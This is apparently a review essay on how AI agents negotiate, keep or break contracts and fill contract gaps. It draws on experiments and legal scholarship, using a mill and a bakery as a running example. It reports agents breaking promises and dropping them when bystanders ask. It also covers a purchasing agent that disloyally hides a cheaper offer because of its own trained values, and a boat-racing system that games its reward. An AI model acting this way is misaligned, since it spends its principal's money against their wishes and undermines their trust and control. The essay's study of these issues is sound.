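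Evidence from real businesses is much thinner. In Project Deal, Anthropic's employees met to exchange the goods themselves, so the trial couldn't show whether their agents would have delivered. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a real case, though it involves a job rather than a supply contract. Luna, an AI agent that manages a store in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's lateness policy but lost track of it, and enforced it only after a reminder. If a bakery's agent lost track of a delivery deadline in the same way, it could unintentionally waive the bakery's right to prompt delivery.

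## Does a renegotiable contract still work when both sides are AI agents?

The agents in the catering simulation couldn't ask for new terms, and Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work. Yao and colleagues tested it in October 2026 by having language models play the hold-up game from Hoppe and Schmitz's lab experiment. People in that experiment adapted the unit more often with a renegotiable option than with no contract, although in theory the option was worthless. The language models behaved as the theory predicts, so firms can't assume that a clause that works between people will also work between their agents.

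### No one adapts when the price can be reopened

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play both buyer and seller in 96 business scenarios. Each agent's prompt included the full rules and an instruction to maximize its own firm's profit. The agents saw each other's moves but couldn't exchange messages. In one scenario, the seller could adapt a water-treatment unit to the fittings in an aquarium's tank walls. Adapting it cost $8,000 and raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and the option price was $15,000. Half the scenarios used triple these amounts, but all figures here are on the original scale.

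In games between Opus and Sol, or between two copies of Sol, sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with an option that ruled out renegotiation. They adapted it in none of the 864 games with no contract, a renegotiable option, or a reference price. The reference price was a new condition in which the prompt mentioned $15,000 as a common but non-binding price. When the contract fixed the price at $15,000, every buyer refused to sign, again as predicted.

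One Opus seller explained that the buyer would decline the renegotiable option and offer about zero, which the seller would accept, so adapting would cost $8,000 "with no revenue gain". The seller didn't adapt, and the two firms together made $10,000 instead of $14,000, though neither broke a promise or started a dispute. If a mill's agent decides against a special grinder for the same reason, the bakery will see only that it keeps getting ordinary flour.

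### Were the sellers right to expect so little?

Because no seller adapted, these games couldn't show what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit and asked what they would do. None bought at the option price, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000.

The researchers also continued the conversations of buyers who had already entered a deal. Sol's offers stayed just as low. Opus offered at least $8,000 in 11 of 64 conversations with no contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. If the written price had made buyers feel obliged to pay more, these offers should have been more common with the renegotiable option. Adapting raised buyers' offers by at most about $1,430 on average.

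The AI sellers showed no sign of the resentment that might have forced buyers to offer more in the human experiment. Yao and colleagues gave 768 sellers a scenario in which the seller had adapted the unit and was offered either $1,000 or half the cost of adapting it. All of them accepted. One Opus seller noted that the deal was a one-off, "so rejecting buys no future leverage".

There was one small hint of resentment. When the prompts didn't ask for a written reason, Opus sellers rejected an offer of zero in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 with no contract. But a seller loses nothing by rejecting zero, and a buyer can avoid the problem by offering slightly more.

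### Was it the prompt, or a memorized answer?

Sellers made the same choices after the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit, which might have produced textbook behavior by itself. The same was true when the rules were in ordinary business language with no payoff formulas, when no prompt mentioned profit at all, and when the prompt no longer said that the deal was a one-off. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played against Sol with almost the same results. Across all versions in which theory predicts no adaptation, 2 of 5,194 sellers adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full $22,000, but the buyer offered $1,000.

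These checks show only what the models do by default, because Yao and colleagues never told a buyer to honor the option price or to treat the seller fairly. Such an instruction from the firm might help, since a short warning against breach made a large difference in the catering simulation. The seller would still need a reason to believe that the buyer had received the instruction.

The models might also be repeating a rule from what they had read about the hold-up problem, such as "adapt if the option price covers the cost". To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that simple rules gave the wrong answer. In one game, adapting cost $9,000 and the option price was $17,000, but the buyer valued even the unadapted unit at $24,000, so would have bought it anyway. In another, adapting would have secured a sale at $21,000 but cost $30,000. In a third group of games, the option price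 exceeded the adapted unit's value, so the buyer would never use the option.

Of the 185 sellers who faced such a decision, one adapted. That seller expected the two sides to renegotiate the price, which the clause ruled out. With new numbers that made adapting worthwhile, every seller adapted. The sellers therefore seem to have worked out their best move from the numbers they were given. They had an easier task than a real supplier would, because the prompt stated exactly what the unit was worth to the buyer.

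### When the seller names the price

In another set of games, Yao and colleagues let the seller make the final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The table shows how many sellers adapted.

| | Buyer names the price | Seller names the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| Renegotiable option at $15,000 | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

This is because, as the second section explains, a seller that sets the price can keep nearly all the value it adds when there is no contract. Every buyer here paid the asking price, which was close to the full $22,000.

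The renegotiable option caps the price of an adapted unit at $15,000, so the seller does better by not adapting it. All 192 sellers left the unit unadapted, waited for the buyer to decline the option, and then sold the unit for $9,000 to $10,000.

An option that is useless when the buyer has the stronger position is therefore harmful when the seller does. A mill that is the only supplier of a special flour should be wary of giving the bakery a price cap while leaving everything else open, even though the cap looks like an ordinary commitment.

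### What a single offer leaves out

The comparison with people is limited because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played for money in a laboratory, while the agents answered prompts, and no one has put people and language models through the same procedure. Still, the gap is wide. People adapted in 67.2% of pairs under the renegotiable option, and the agents in the main games never did.

Real renegotiation also usually takes more than one offer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution.

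Language models that can haggle will therefore probably find a deal that suits both sides after the seller has adapted the unit. But, as explained earlier, the seller will adapt it only if it expects to capture more than two-thirds of the value it adds, so even an equal split would not be enough.

Conversation might help more. Yao and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Ellingsen and Johannesson that promises and threats reduced hold-up among people in a laboratory, partly because people who care about fairness can make believable promises. Language models that pay only what they must would have a harder time convincing each other.

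Nothing unexpected happens in this game either. In the second section's example, where the buyer's plans might change, a firm option was better if the chance of a change was below about 24%. That calculation assumed sellers never adapt if the price is open, which was too pessimistic for people but accurate for these agents. Firms that use such agents therefore have more reason to want a price they can't reopen. But the rules of the game enforced the ban on renegotiation, and two real firms can usually agree to drop such a ban.

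### A board game with promises

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own contracts. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same color. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing.

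In the main version, the agents can't hand chips over directly. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and either can break its promise. An agent that has already received help may therefore have an incentive not to return it. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Before the first move, some pairs could spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract. If the contract was in code, another model turned the agreement into a list of squares and who would supply the chips for each one, and both agents had to accept the list. The program then moved the chips automatically. An agent that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero.

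A natural-language contract consisted of the negotiation conversation. Before each move, a judge model reread it and decided whether the agents had agreed on help with that square. If they had, the program transferred the chip, so the agents couldn't break these promises either.

On 20 of the boards, each agent needed two chips from the other. On these boards, both agents finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts.

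### Why the looser contract did worse

Most contracts of both kinds were incomplete. They covered an average of about 1.3 squares per agent, but each agent needed two. The agents still had to make further deals during the game, and those with natural-language contracts made fewer.

| On boards where each agent needed the other | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares covered by the contract, per game | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |
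| Further deals proposed, per game | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further deals accepted, per game | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | 74% | 94% |

Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the natural-language contract. An agent would reason that it already had a contract and didn't need to trade, then get stuck before the last squares. The same thing happened in a version of the game where agents could swap chips on the spot. Pairs with natural-language contracts earned 64% of the available points on these boards, compared with 93% for pairs with no contract.

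The judge doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, although this check wouldn't reveal moves it wrongly refused. More likely, the coded contracts did better because they were short. Agents with a coded contract could look at a list of exactly which squares it covered, while the others had to search a long conversation. A one-page summary in plain English, approved by both sides, might have worked as well as code, but the experiment didn't include one.

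A loose agreement helps only if the agents use the room it leaves for later cooperation. If a bakery's agent treats a supplier's vague promise of "help in a shortage" as a guarantee of flour, it may not look for another supplier until the flour has run out.

The kind of contract also affected how the agents divided the gains. On 40 boards, one agent could finish alone and the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. In about half the cases, both agents agreed to pay for the same number of squares, even though only one needed help. When Wyse and colleagues had the agents bargain over points for finishing instead, 39% of these boards ended with payments going to only one agent.

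All six models in the study date from 2025, and the newer models that Yao and colleagues tested may handle a loose contract better. In most games, each model played against a copy of itself, but a smaller test paired different models. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of 133. Against Qwen with no contract, GPT-4.1 averaged about 3 points or fewer. With coded contracts, it averaged 54 points when it moved first and 48.5 when Qwen did. An agent that deals with unfamiliar agents may therefore gain much more from an enforceable contract than one that deals with copies of itself.

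CT-Bench doesn't include disruptions such as export bans or late trucks. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome. The parties can also write code that doesn't capture what they want. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The paper suggests having an AI agent search for results that satisfy the code but would be useless to the parties, and show them to the parties before anyone signs. That would catch mistakes in the code, but not events that nobody thought of.

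### Enforceable terms or trust

An employer that can't fully control how hard someone works can write enforceable incentives into the contract, or can promise a bonus for good work without being bound to pay it. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007) found that people in the employer's role mostly chose the unenforceable bonus, which worked better than enforceable incentives when some players were fair-minded.

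In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), Kirshner, Pan and Wu put language models in the employer's role. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the models mostly chose enforceable incentives where people often chose a voluntary bonus. This is sensible if the other side behaves like the buyers in the hold-up game, since a promised bonus is worth little from an agent that pays only what it must. It may be a poor choice when dealing with a person or a more generous model.

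Some models seem more generous. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent chose between keeping a reward and paying to find out which option would harm another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol helped when it stood to gain and stopped almost exactly where helping became a loss. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the cases where it would lose by helping, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both understood the payoffs.

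In their written reasons, the agents sometimes put the other agent's safety first, so they might not behave the same way in a purely commercial deal. Fable 5's generosity also depended on the setting. In a version without scripted partners, it bought the information 56% of the time when the fee was zero, but only 6% of the time when the fee was modest.

### Does dealing repeatedly help?

A buyer that expects to need the seller again has a reason not to exploit it. Leaving out the sentence that called the deal a one-off didn't test whether this reason restrains buyers, because the agents still had no future deals to lose.

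Suppose the two firms trade every quarter and the buyer is supposed to pay $15,000 for an adapted unit. If it offers almost nothing instead, it gains about $15,000 once. If the seller then refuses to deal with it again, the buyer loses its $7,000 profit in every later quarter. By the condition for cooperation given earlier, the buyer should pay the full price as long as d, the weight it puts on the next quarter, is at least 15/22, or about 0.68.

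But if the seller responds by going back to unadapted units and accepting almost nothing for them, the buyer makes $10,000 a quarter, more than it made by paying the agreed price. Repetition therefore protects the seller only if it is willing to stop selling to a buyer that cheats.

Language models haven't always been willing to do that. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. Repeated dealing over 16 rounds did little to keep the sellers honest, because the customers, also language models, didn't punish dishonesty. The sellers' goals mattered more. Sellers that cared about fairness or total gains left customers better off than self-interested sellers did. The models in the catering simulation were much stricter, but their contracts explicitly allowed them to stop performing after a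 breach. Agents may therefore be more likely to walk away when their contract gives them the right to.

The results of *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labor market, are more encouraging. Agents that posted jobs and agents that did them formed lasting trading relationships without being told to, though some employers still underpaid. Agents with better payment records tended to end up richer, but honest payment may not have caused the wealth, since richer agents can also afford to pay more reliably.

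Repetition may not fix misunderstandings between different models either. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played games in which they announced their intentions before acting. The models interpreted these announcements differently, so in mixed groups some consistently won and others lost, and ten rounds of play didn't correct this.

### Changing a deal after a shock

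None of these experiments tests whether two agents can change their agreement without losing track of what each side still owes, which is what the flour contract needs after an export ban. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its main example, a buyer, a supplier and a trucking company have agreed on the delivery of 90 units. A road closes, and the trucking company's agent proposes a later date. If the amendment mentions only the date, the trucking company may think the deadline has moved while the buyer still expects the goods on the original day and the supplier still expects payment under the old terms.

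The study's software keeps a list of every outstanding obligation, including payments that aren't due yet. It rejects any amendment that doesn't specify what happens to each of them, and the old terms stay in force until every firm whose consent is needed has approved the same text. In test cases chosen to challenge this check, 74% of outcomes were correct with it and 32% without it. The check did not compare prices or decide who should bear the cost of the closed road, so it makes renegotiation more orderly but not fairer. Other comparisons in the study were less clear, and one had the opposite result.

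An agent also has to know whose consent counts. If the mill has promised to deliver flour to the bakery on Thursday, only the bakery can release the mill from that promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models also reinstated a released promise when a bystander asked them to.

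A mill's agent with this weakness might cancel Thursday's flour because a truck driver said the bakery didn't need it. Telling the models who may release a promise made them much less likely to defer to the wrong people. They also needed a record of the promise's current status to deal with bystanders who tried to revive it, and an agent can keep that record itself. The chats were all in English, and because they were scripted, they don't show how agents would cope with a counterparty that lies about who has agreed to what.

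## Can an AI supply a missing term as the parties would have?

An agent can adjust an incomplete agreement in good faith only if it has some idea of what the two sides would have agreed about the event that occurred. Shavell's test for an innocent breach and the German rule for adapting contracts also depend on this. If nobody can tell what the mill and the bakery would have agreed about an export ban, the bakery's agent can fairly say that it has only the written words to rely on. The agent has less excuse for reading the contract literally if a language model can usually infer what they would have agreed from the rest of the contract.

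Legal scholars have mostly assumed that a contract gives little evidence about events it doesn't mention. On that view, a judge who fills a gap is applying general rules or personal opinions about policy.

### Recovering a hidden term

In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), law professors Arbel and Hoffman tested this assumption on three real contracts from American court files, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. For each contract, they invented a dispute, hid a term, and asked readers to work out what it was. Because the parties had written the hidden term, there was a right answer.

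In the first, a rapper canceled a concert after a fall, and the hidden term determined whether the booking agency still earned its commission. In the second, an injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement without telling his lawyers, who wanted their fee. In the third, a drinks company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused them after the manufacturer had made them. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges, and they chose among four answers. Six language models each took the same test 20 times.

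| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| General public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Models with the contract | 88% |
| Models with only the contract's title | 68% |
| Models with a contract rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |

The lawyers' lead over the public is small enough that it could be chance. They did worse than the public on the bottles, mostly because they assumed the buyer had to pay only for signed orders. That is common, but these parties had also made the buyer responsible for its forecasts. The models ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

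A second, harder question asked about the limits of the hidden term or the amount due. Models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time and people about 26%, compared with 6% for guessing. In 84 runs, a model correctly said that the drinks company had to pay for the bottles, but it never got the price right. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract, although the hidden term let the manufacturer charge current prices, or the cost of materials plus storage. So an agent might correctly decide that the mill owes the bakery something during an export ban but get the amount wrong.

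### How much the contract itself contributed

Models did fairly well without reading the contract (fifth row of the table). They beat guessing by 43 percentage points with only the title and by 63 with the full text, so about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing came from knowing how such deals usually work. Reading the full text didn't help them with the settlement and bottle contracts, but it helped a lot with the concert contract, where they did barely better than guessing without it.

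For the last row, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts so that, for example, a deal favoring the buyer favored the seller instead. The models' predictions shifted with the text, but not enough, and Arbel and Hoffman called them "excessively obstinate".

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts, almost all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 or 2026. The same six models recovered 87% of the hidden terms. Memory can't explain this, because 112 of the contracts became public after two of the models had finished training, and those two did just as well on them. Accuracy was highest for standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and lowest for promises to cover the other side's losses (61%), which lawyers tend to negotiate case by case.

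The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market practice or legal rule, and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the usual rule, as in a license that let the buyer pass its rights to anyone without asking. Another model sorted the terms into these two groups, so the split is rough. Arbel and Hoffman point out that even this lower figure is higher than the score of every group of people they tested, but the comparison means little because no people read these 119 contracts and the lawyers' 59% comes from three other disputes.

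Another test used 145 yes-or-no disputes, in case the models were just good at multiple-choice tests. In an initial set of 60, models picked the right side 76% of the time from a description of the dispute alone, and 82% with the contract. On the disputes that other models had found hard, the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question.

A bakery's agent can therefore learn a lot from a model about what firms like these usually agree to, but less about whether this mill and this bakery agreed to something else.

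### From hidden terms to terms nobody wrote

A term that the parties did write can leave traces elsewhere in the contract. Another section of the concert contract, the only one of the three that models needed to read, included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". If the parties had never thought about cancellations, that sentence probably wouldn't have been there either. If the parties to a flour contract never considered export bans, their contract will contain no such hint.

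Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that real gaps may be easier or harder to fill than the hidden terms. They may be easier because people tend to leave out what is obvious. But the gaps that cause lawsuits are more likely to involve surprises or disagreements. In Arbel and Hoffman's data, only about one in five of the 119 hidden terms was unusual. If half the gaps in real disputes called for an unusual term, the same success rates on usual and unusual terms would give an overall rate of about 77% instead of 87%.

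For some gaps, the parties had no shared answer to recover. The mill and the bakery may have left out export bans on purpose because they knew they would disagree. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a prediction is of little use in such cases, but a model that has to choose among four answers will still choose one.

The flour contract poses another problem because two AI agents wrote it. Arbel and Hoffman's method works because people make trade-offs when they bargain, so the price, for example, reflects who bears which risk. One model may be very good at predicting what another would have written, but its prediction may not show what the mill or the bakery wanted. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts may have to look at the principals' instructions instead. If the bakery told its agent to get a price that would hold whatever happened to wheat, that instruction is better evidence than any prediction,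 even though an agent's records are a poor guide to why it acted.

### Does the answer depend on the wording of the question?

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, criticized earlier work in which Arbel and Hoffman asked models what disputed contract terms meant. One of their examples was a Florida couple's prenuptial agreement, which counted the marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing date applied.

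The model that Arbel and Hoffman used favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. It is no longer available, and the later version that Grimmelmann and colleagues tried favored the first filing by more than 2 to 1. Small changes in wording also changed the later model's answer. It favored "first" when completing "the ___ filing", but "second" when completing "the date of the ___ filing". Offered a choice between A and B, it almost always picked A, whichever date A stood for.

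These models are old, and they had to answer without reasoning first. The 2026 tests shuffled the answers or balanced their positions, and six newer models mostly agreed with one another. But all six missed the same five of the 119 contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Agreement among six models is little better evidence than one model's answer when they share the same expectations about what is normal.

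Grimmelmann and colleagues also objected that even a perfectly consistent method might not measure what a contract means, and that no experiment could check this because nobody has access to the right answer. Hiding a written term is a good reply to that objection, but only for terms that somebody wrote.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi ran the most extensive test of how wording affects models' judgments. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that he put five disputes to models in 2,000 different wordings each and found the models unreliable. Arbel and Hoffman answer that Choi reported how widely the models' judgments spread, but not how often the verdict changed. They calculate from his figures that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of the wordings in two of the disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and roughly 30% to 50% in the other two. They add that people also disagree a lot. In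 a part of Choi's study about the everyday meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person was about as far from the average human answer as the models were.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) gives some support to this defense. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. That wouldn't make GPT-4.1 reliable in the two disputes where its answers were close to a coin toss, but an agent can easily detect such cases by asking the same question in 50 different ways. If the answer keeps changing, the contract probably doesn't settle the matter, and the agent should talk to the counterparty instead of announcing what the contract implies. If the answer holds steady, it is a reasonable opening proposal.

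### When the agent that fills the gap has a side

An agent working for the mill or the bakery has a reason to word the question in its principal's favor. The bakery's agent might ask whether a seller that promised a fixed price should bear the risk of higher costs. The mill's agent might ask whether two sensible firms would have required the mill to make flour at a loss to both. Each agent could then truthfully report that a model had given the answer that favors its principal.

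The framing of a question has some effect on an AI's answer even when the AI has no stake in the result. In the yes-or-no disputes, Arbel and Hoffman asked in one session whether the first party should win and in another whether the second party should. The two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

Arbel and Hoffman would have courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can challenge. Whoever offers it would have to disclose the model and its version, the prompt, any other instructions and the tools the model could use. The other side could then run its own query, and the judge would still decide and give reasons. Before anyone sues, two agents could do much the same by agreeing on a neutral description of the event and giving it to a fresh copy of a model that doesn't know who is asking. The judge model in the CT-Bench board game had a similar role, though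 it determined only what the players had already agreed.

Arbel and Hoffman also propose that parties include a "Choice of Model" clause in their contract. It would name the model that will interpret silent or ambiguous parts of the contract, and say how the parties must prompt it. Contracts already name the law that governs them, and some name a dictionary. The clause would keep the parties from looking for a model that favors their side after a dispute has begun, although courts might not always enforce the clause.

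Models are replaced sooner than dictionaries. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, as references to technical standards often do. The prenuptial agreement shows the risk, because the version OpenAI had recommended as a replacement reversed the old version's answer. Firms that want certainty could instead name a fixed version, if the supplier promises to keep it running. Naming a panel of models has limited benefit because their errors overlap. A panel can also fail to produce an answer, as happened with eight of the 119 contracts when Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority.

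The clause may be most useful before signing. The mill and the bakery could have the chosen model list events the contract doesn't cover and how it would resolve each one. If both like the answer about export bans, they can leave bans out of the contract and know how the model would resolve one. This might also ease the problem of clauses that reveal what a party knows, because the subject would come from the model's list rather than from the mill. But a mill that dislikes the answer may sign anyway and hope no ban comes. If one did, a court would have to decide whether the mill's silence counts as consent.

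### Contracts that set their own terms

A more ambitious idea is to let software fill the gaps throughout the life of the contract. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes agreements in which the parties state only a general aim, and software turns it into specific instructions using information gathered after signing. Unlike a smart contract, a self-driving contract doesn't enforce itself, so if one party breaches it by ignoring the instructions, the other has to go to court. Early versions existed in 2017, such as car insurance whose price changed with data from a device in the customer's car.

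In the main example, a manufacturer makes desks for $500 each and a supplier resells them for $1,000. They agree to split the gain equally, so the price starts at $750. If the manufacturer's cost rises to $800, the software raises the price to $900. If the cost rises above $1,000, the software requires the manufacturer to stop making desks and pay the supplier enough to leave it no worse off.

The parties then have nothing useful to renegotiate, because the software has already made any change that would benefit both sides. Efficient breach also disappears, since the contract specifies when not to deliver. Casey and Niblett conclude that a request for new terms would usually be a sign that the software had made a mistake or that someone was trying to exploit it. They also expect less hold-up, because neither side can use a gap to demand a better deal.

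That last claim depends on whether the software counts the seller's costs. In the hold-up game, an equal split of the unit's value isn't enough to make the seller spend €8 on adapting it. If the software subtracts the €8 before splitting the value, the seller will adapt the unit, because it keeps €7 by doing so and €5 otherwise. But the software must then check whether the seller adapted the unit, which is as hard for software as for a court.

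The flour contract shows that the aim can have gaps too. Suppose the aim is to maximize the two firms' combined gain and divide it as they did at the start, with 40% for the mill and 60% for the bakery. When the mill's cost rises to $1.20 per kg, the software raises the price from $1.00 to $1.24. A bakery that signed to protect itself from wheat prices would be furious. The mill would also have less reason to look for cheaper wheat, because it would keep only 40 cents of every dollar it saved. The parties could have added that the mill bears the risk of rising costs. The software would then keep the price at $1.00, and if the cost reached $1.50, it would cancel the order and have the mill pay the bakery $0.30 per kg. Both aims are sensible, and software can't choose between them unless the parties say which they mean.

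The parties also have to include any unusual preferences in the aim. A bakery known for one loaf would have to say at signing that the flour was worth $1.60 to it, or the software would cancel deliveries the bakery badly needed. Casey and Niblett see this as an advantage, because the requirement discourages parties from inventing special needs later. They are more worried about who supplies the software. If one side writes it, especially a company dealing with consumers, that side can use the code to hide terms that favor it. They expect independent suppliers, perhaps arbitration firms, to meet the demand, and think courts should pay more attention to where the software came from than to whether a price looks extreme.

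### Will cheap drafting make contracts complete?

If models can foresee events and write clauses for pennies, parties might need less gap filling of any kind. Rinehart (2025) considers this in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, in light of a paper by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. The three economists separate the cost of writing precise terms from the cost of proving later what someone did. They find that even a tiny writing cost makes it best to leave a contract imprecise, however much money is at stake, while the cost of proof doesn't have this effect.

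Each further step of precision in a contract costs more to write and adds less value. If a contract sorts flour into ten grades and the parties must be able to tell each grade from every other, they need 45 distinctions. An eleventh grade adds ten more, and a hundred-and-first would add 100. Each new grade also matters for a smaller range of flour, so at some point another grade isn't worth writing. By contrast, the parties pay to prove only what actually happened, so the cost of more precise proof stays roughly in line with its value.

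On this account, cheap drafting should make contracts much more detailed, but they would be complete only if drafting were free. Rinehart doubts that even this will happen smoothly, because there may be too many possible events for any computer to list and courts may not accept a model's logs as proof of a breach. The models in the catering simulation also left out useful contingency clauses unless someone prompted them, although writing a clause took almost no effort.

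AI may change contracts as much by making them easier to dispute as by making them easier to draft. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* starts with consumers who use AI to fight companies, such as a New York tenant whose landlord fixed the laundry machines after she sent a letter written by ChatGPT. Hoffman thinks companies could respond by spelling everything out, but that a clear exclusion is easy to challenge because a model can quickly produce three reasons why it doesn't apply. A vague standard such as "reasonable wear and tear" is harder to challenge, since the argument depends on facts that the consumer may not have.

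Hoffman therefore guesses that consumer contracts will become vaguer about when a company must pay and stricter about procedure, with short deadlines for giving notice and long lists of required documents. He also predicts that a well-written complaint will carry less weight once anyone can produce one for free, so companies will look for signs that are harder to fake, such as whether the customer has actually filed a case. He has only early anecdotes to support these predictions.

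Two large firms that negotiate as equals have less reason to write contracts this way. But a small bakery might accept a big mill's standard terms, which require the mill to make "reasonable efforts" to deliver during a shortage and bar the bakery's claim unless it complains in writing within 48 hours. A model could help the bakery argue about what "reasonable efforts" means, but only if the bakery's agent had met the deadline.

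## Who should decide whether to bend an agreement?

An agent that makes allowances for the other side spends its principal's money. If the bakery's agent lets the mill charge $1.20 per kg for a month after the export ban, the bakery pays about $1,600 extra for the same 8,000 kg of flour, even if nobody at the bakery would have agreed to it. A strict agent might save the $1,600 but lose the rush deliveries and other favors that were worth $5,000 a quarter in the earlier example. The bakery bears the loss either way, so it has the best claim to decide, but it uses an agent so that its staff don't have to answer every message from the mill.

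### What authority to buy flour includes

Agency law deals with the same problem among people. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In one of its examples, an assistant who has to send a document overnight may choose the courier if the boss doesn't name one. But if the boss sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may owe the extra $50.

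What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) change the example so that the document is urgent and the boss sets no budget. The assistant then probably has authority to pay $150, even though other services cost $100 and $75. By the same reasoning, an agent told to "buy our flour" could let a truck arrive two hours late if the bakery won't need the flour until the next day.

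Changing the price is different. American courts have generally been slow to conclude that someone with authority to make a contract or collect a debt may also change the terms or release the other side from its obligations. Before the bakery's agent agrees to $1.20, it should be able to point to an instruction that allows this or to similar changes the bakery has accepted before.

Agents also owe their principals obedience and loyalty. Loyalty doesn't oblige the bakery's agent to demand all it can from the mill over this week's late truck, because the bakery may care more about next year's flour. But if the agent excuses the delay, it has to do so for the bakery's sake. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, an agent with a $450 limit finds the same phonograph at $300 and $350. It buys the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values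 the agent learned in training. The buyer stays within budget and never hears of the cheaper offer. Desai and Riedl regard this as disloyal, and the bakery's agent would be doing the same thing if it raised the flour price out of sympathy for the mill's workers. A model like Claude Fable 5 poses this risk, because it usually helped another agent to its own detriment in the experiment described earlier.

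The company that supplies the agent may also have its own interests. In a second version of the phonograph story, it earns a commission from the more expensive seller. A purchasing platform that collected fees from mills could likewise make its agents lenient with them, and the bakery would struggle to tell this leniency from good faith. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents for loyalty and disclosure as well as the usual goals of being helpful, honest and harmless.

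If an agent exceeds its authority, its principal may still have to honor the deal. Under the rule of apparent authority, the bakery may have to pay the new price if its own conduct led the mill to believe the agent could agree to it. When the agent is human, the mill can sue the agent instead. Software has no money and lawsuits don't deter it, so Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. The bakery could set up its ordering system to reject any price above $1.00 unless a manager has signed, which is more reliable than trusting an employee to remember the rule. The bakery should also tell the mill about the limit, because a limit the mill has no reason to suspect may not protect the bakery.

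Principals can also accept an agent's mistake afterwards. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honored those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. He may have been protecting his reputation at his own expense, which any owner is free to do.

### A gap in the instructions and a gap in the deal

A principal can't list every concession its agent may make. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that what people tell an AI to do is a kind of incomplete contract. They were writing mainly about reward functions, which score a learning system's actions. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

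Such failures have much the same causes as gaps in contracts. For example, designers don't know how to build some goals into a reward, just as courts can't verify some facts. Designers may also leave a goal rough on purpose and plan to revise it, as firms leave gaps in a contract when they expect to renegotiate.

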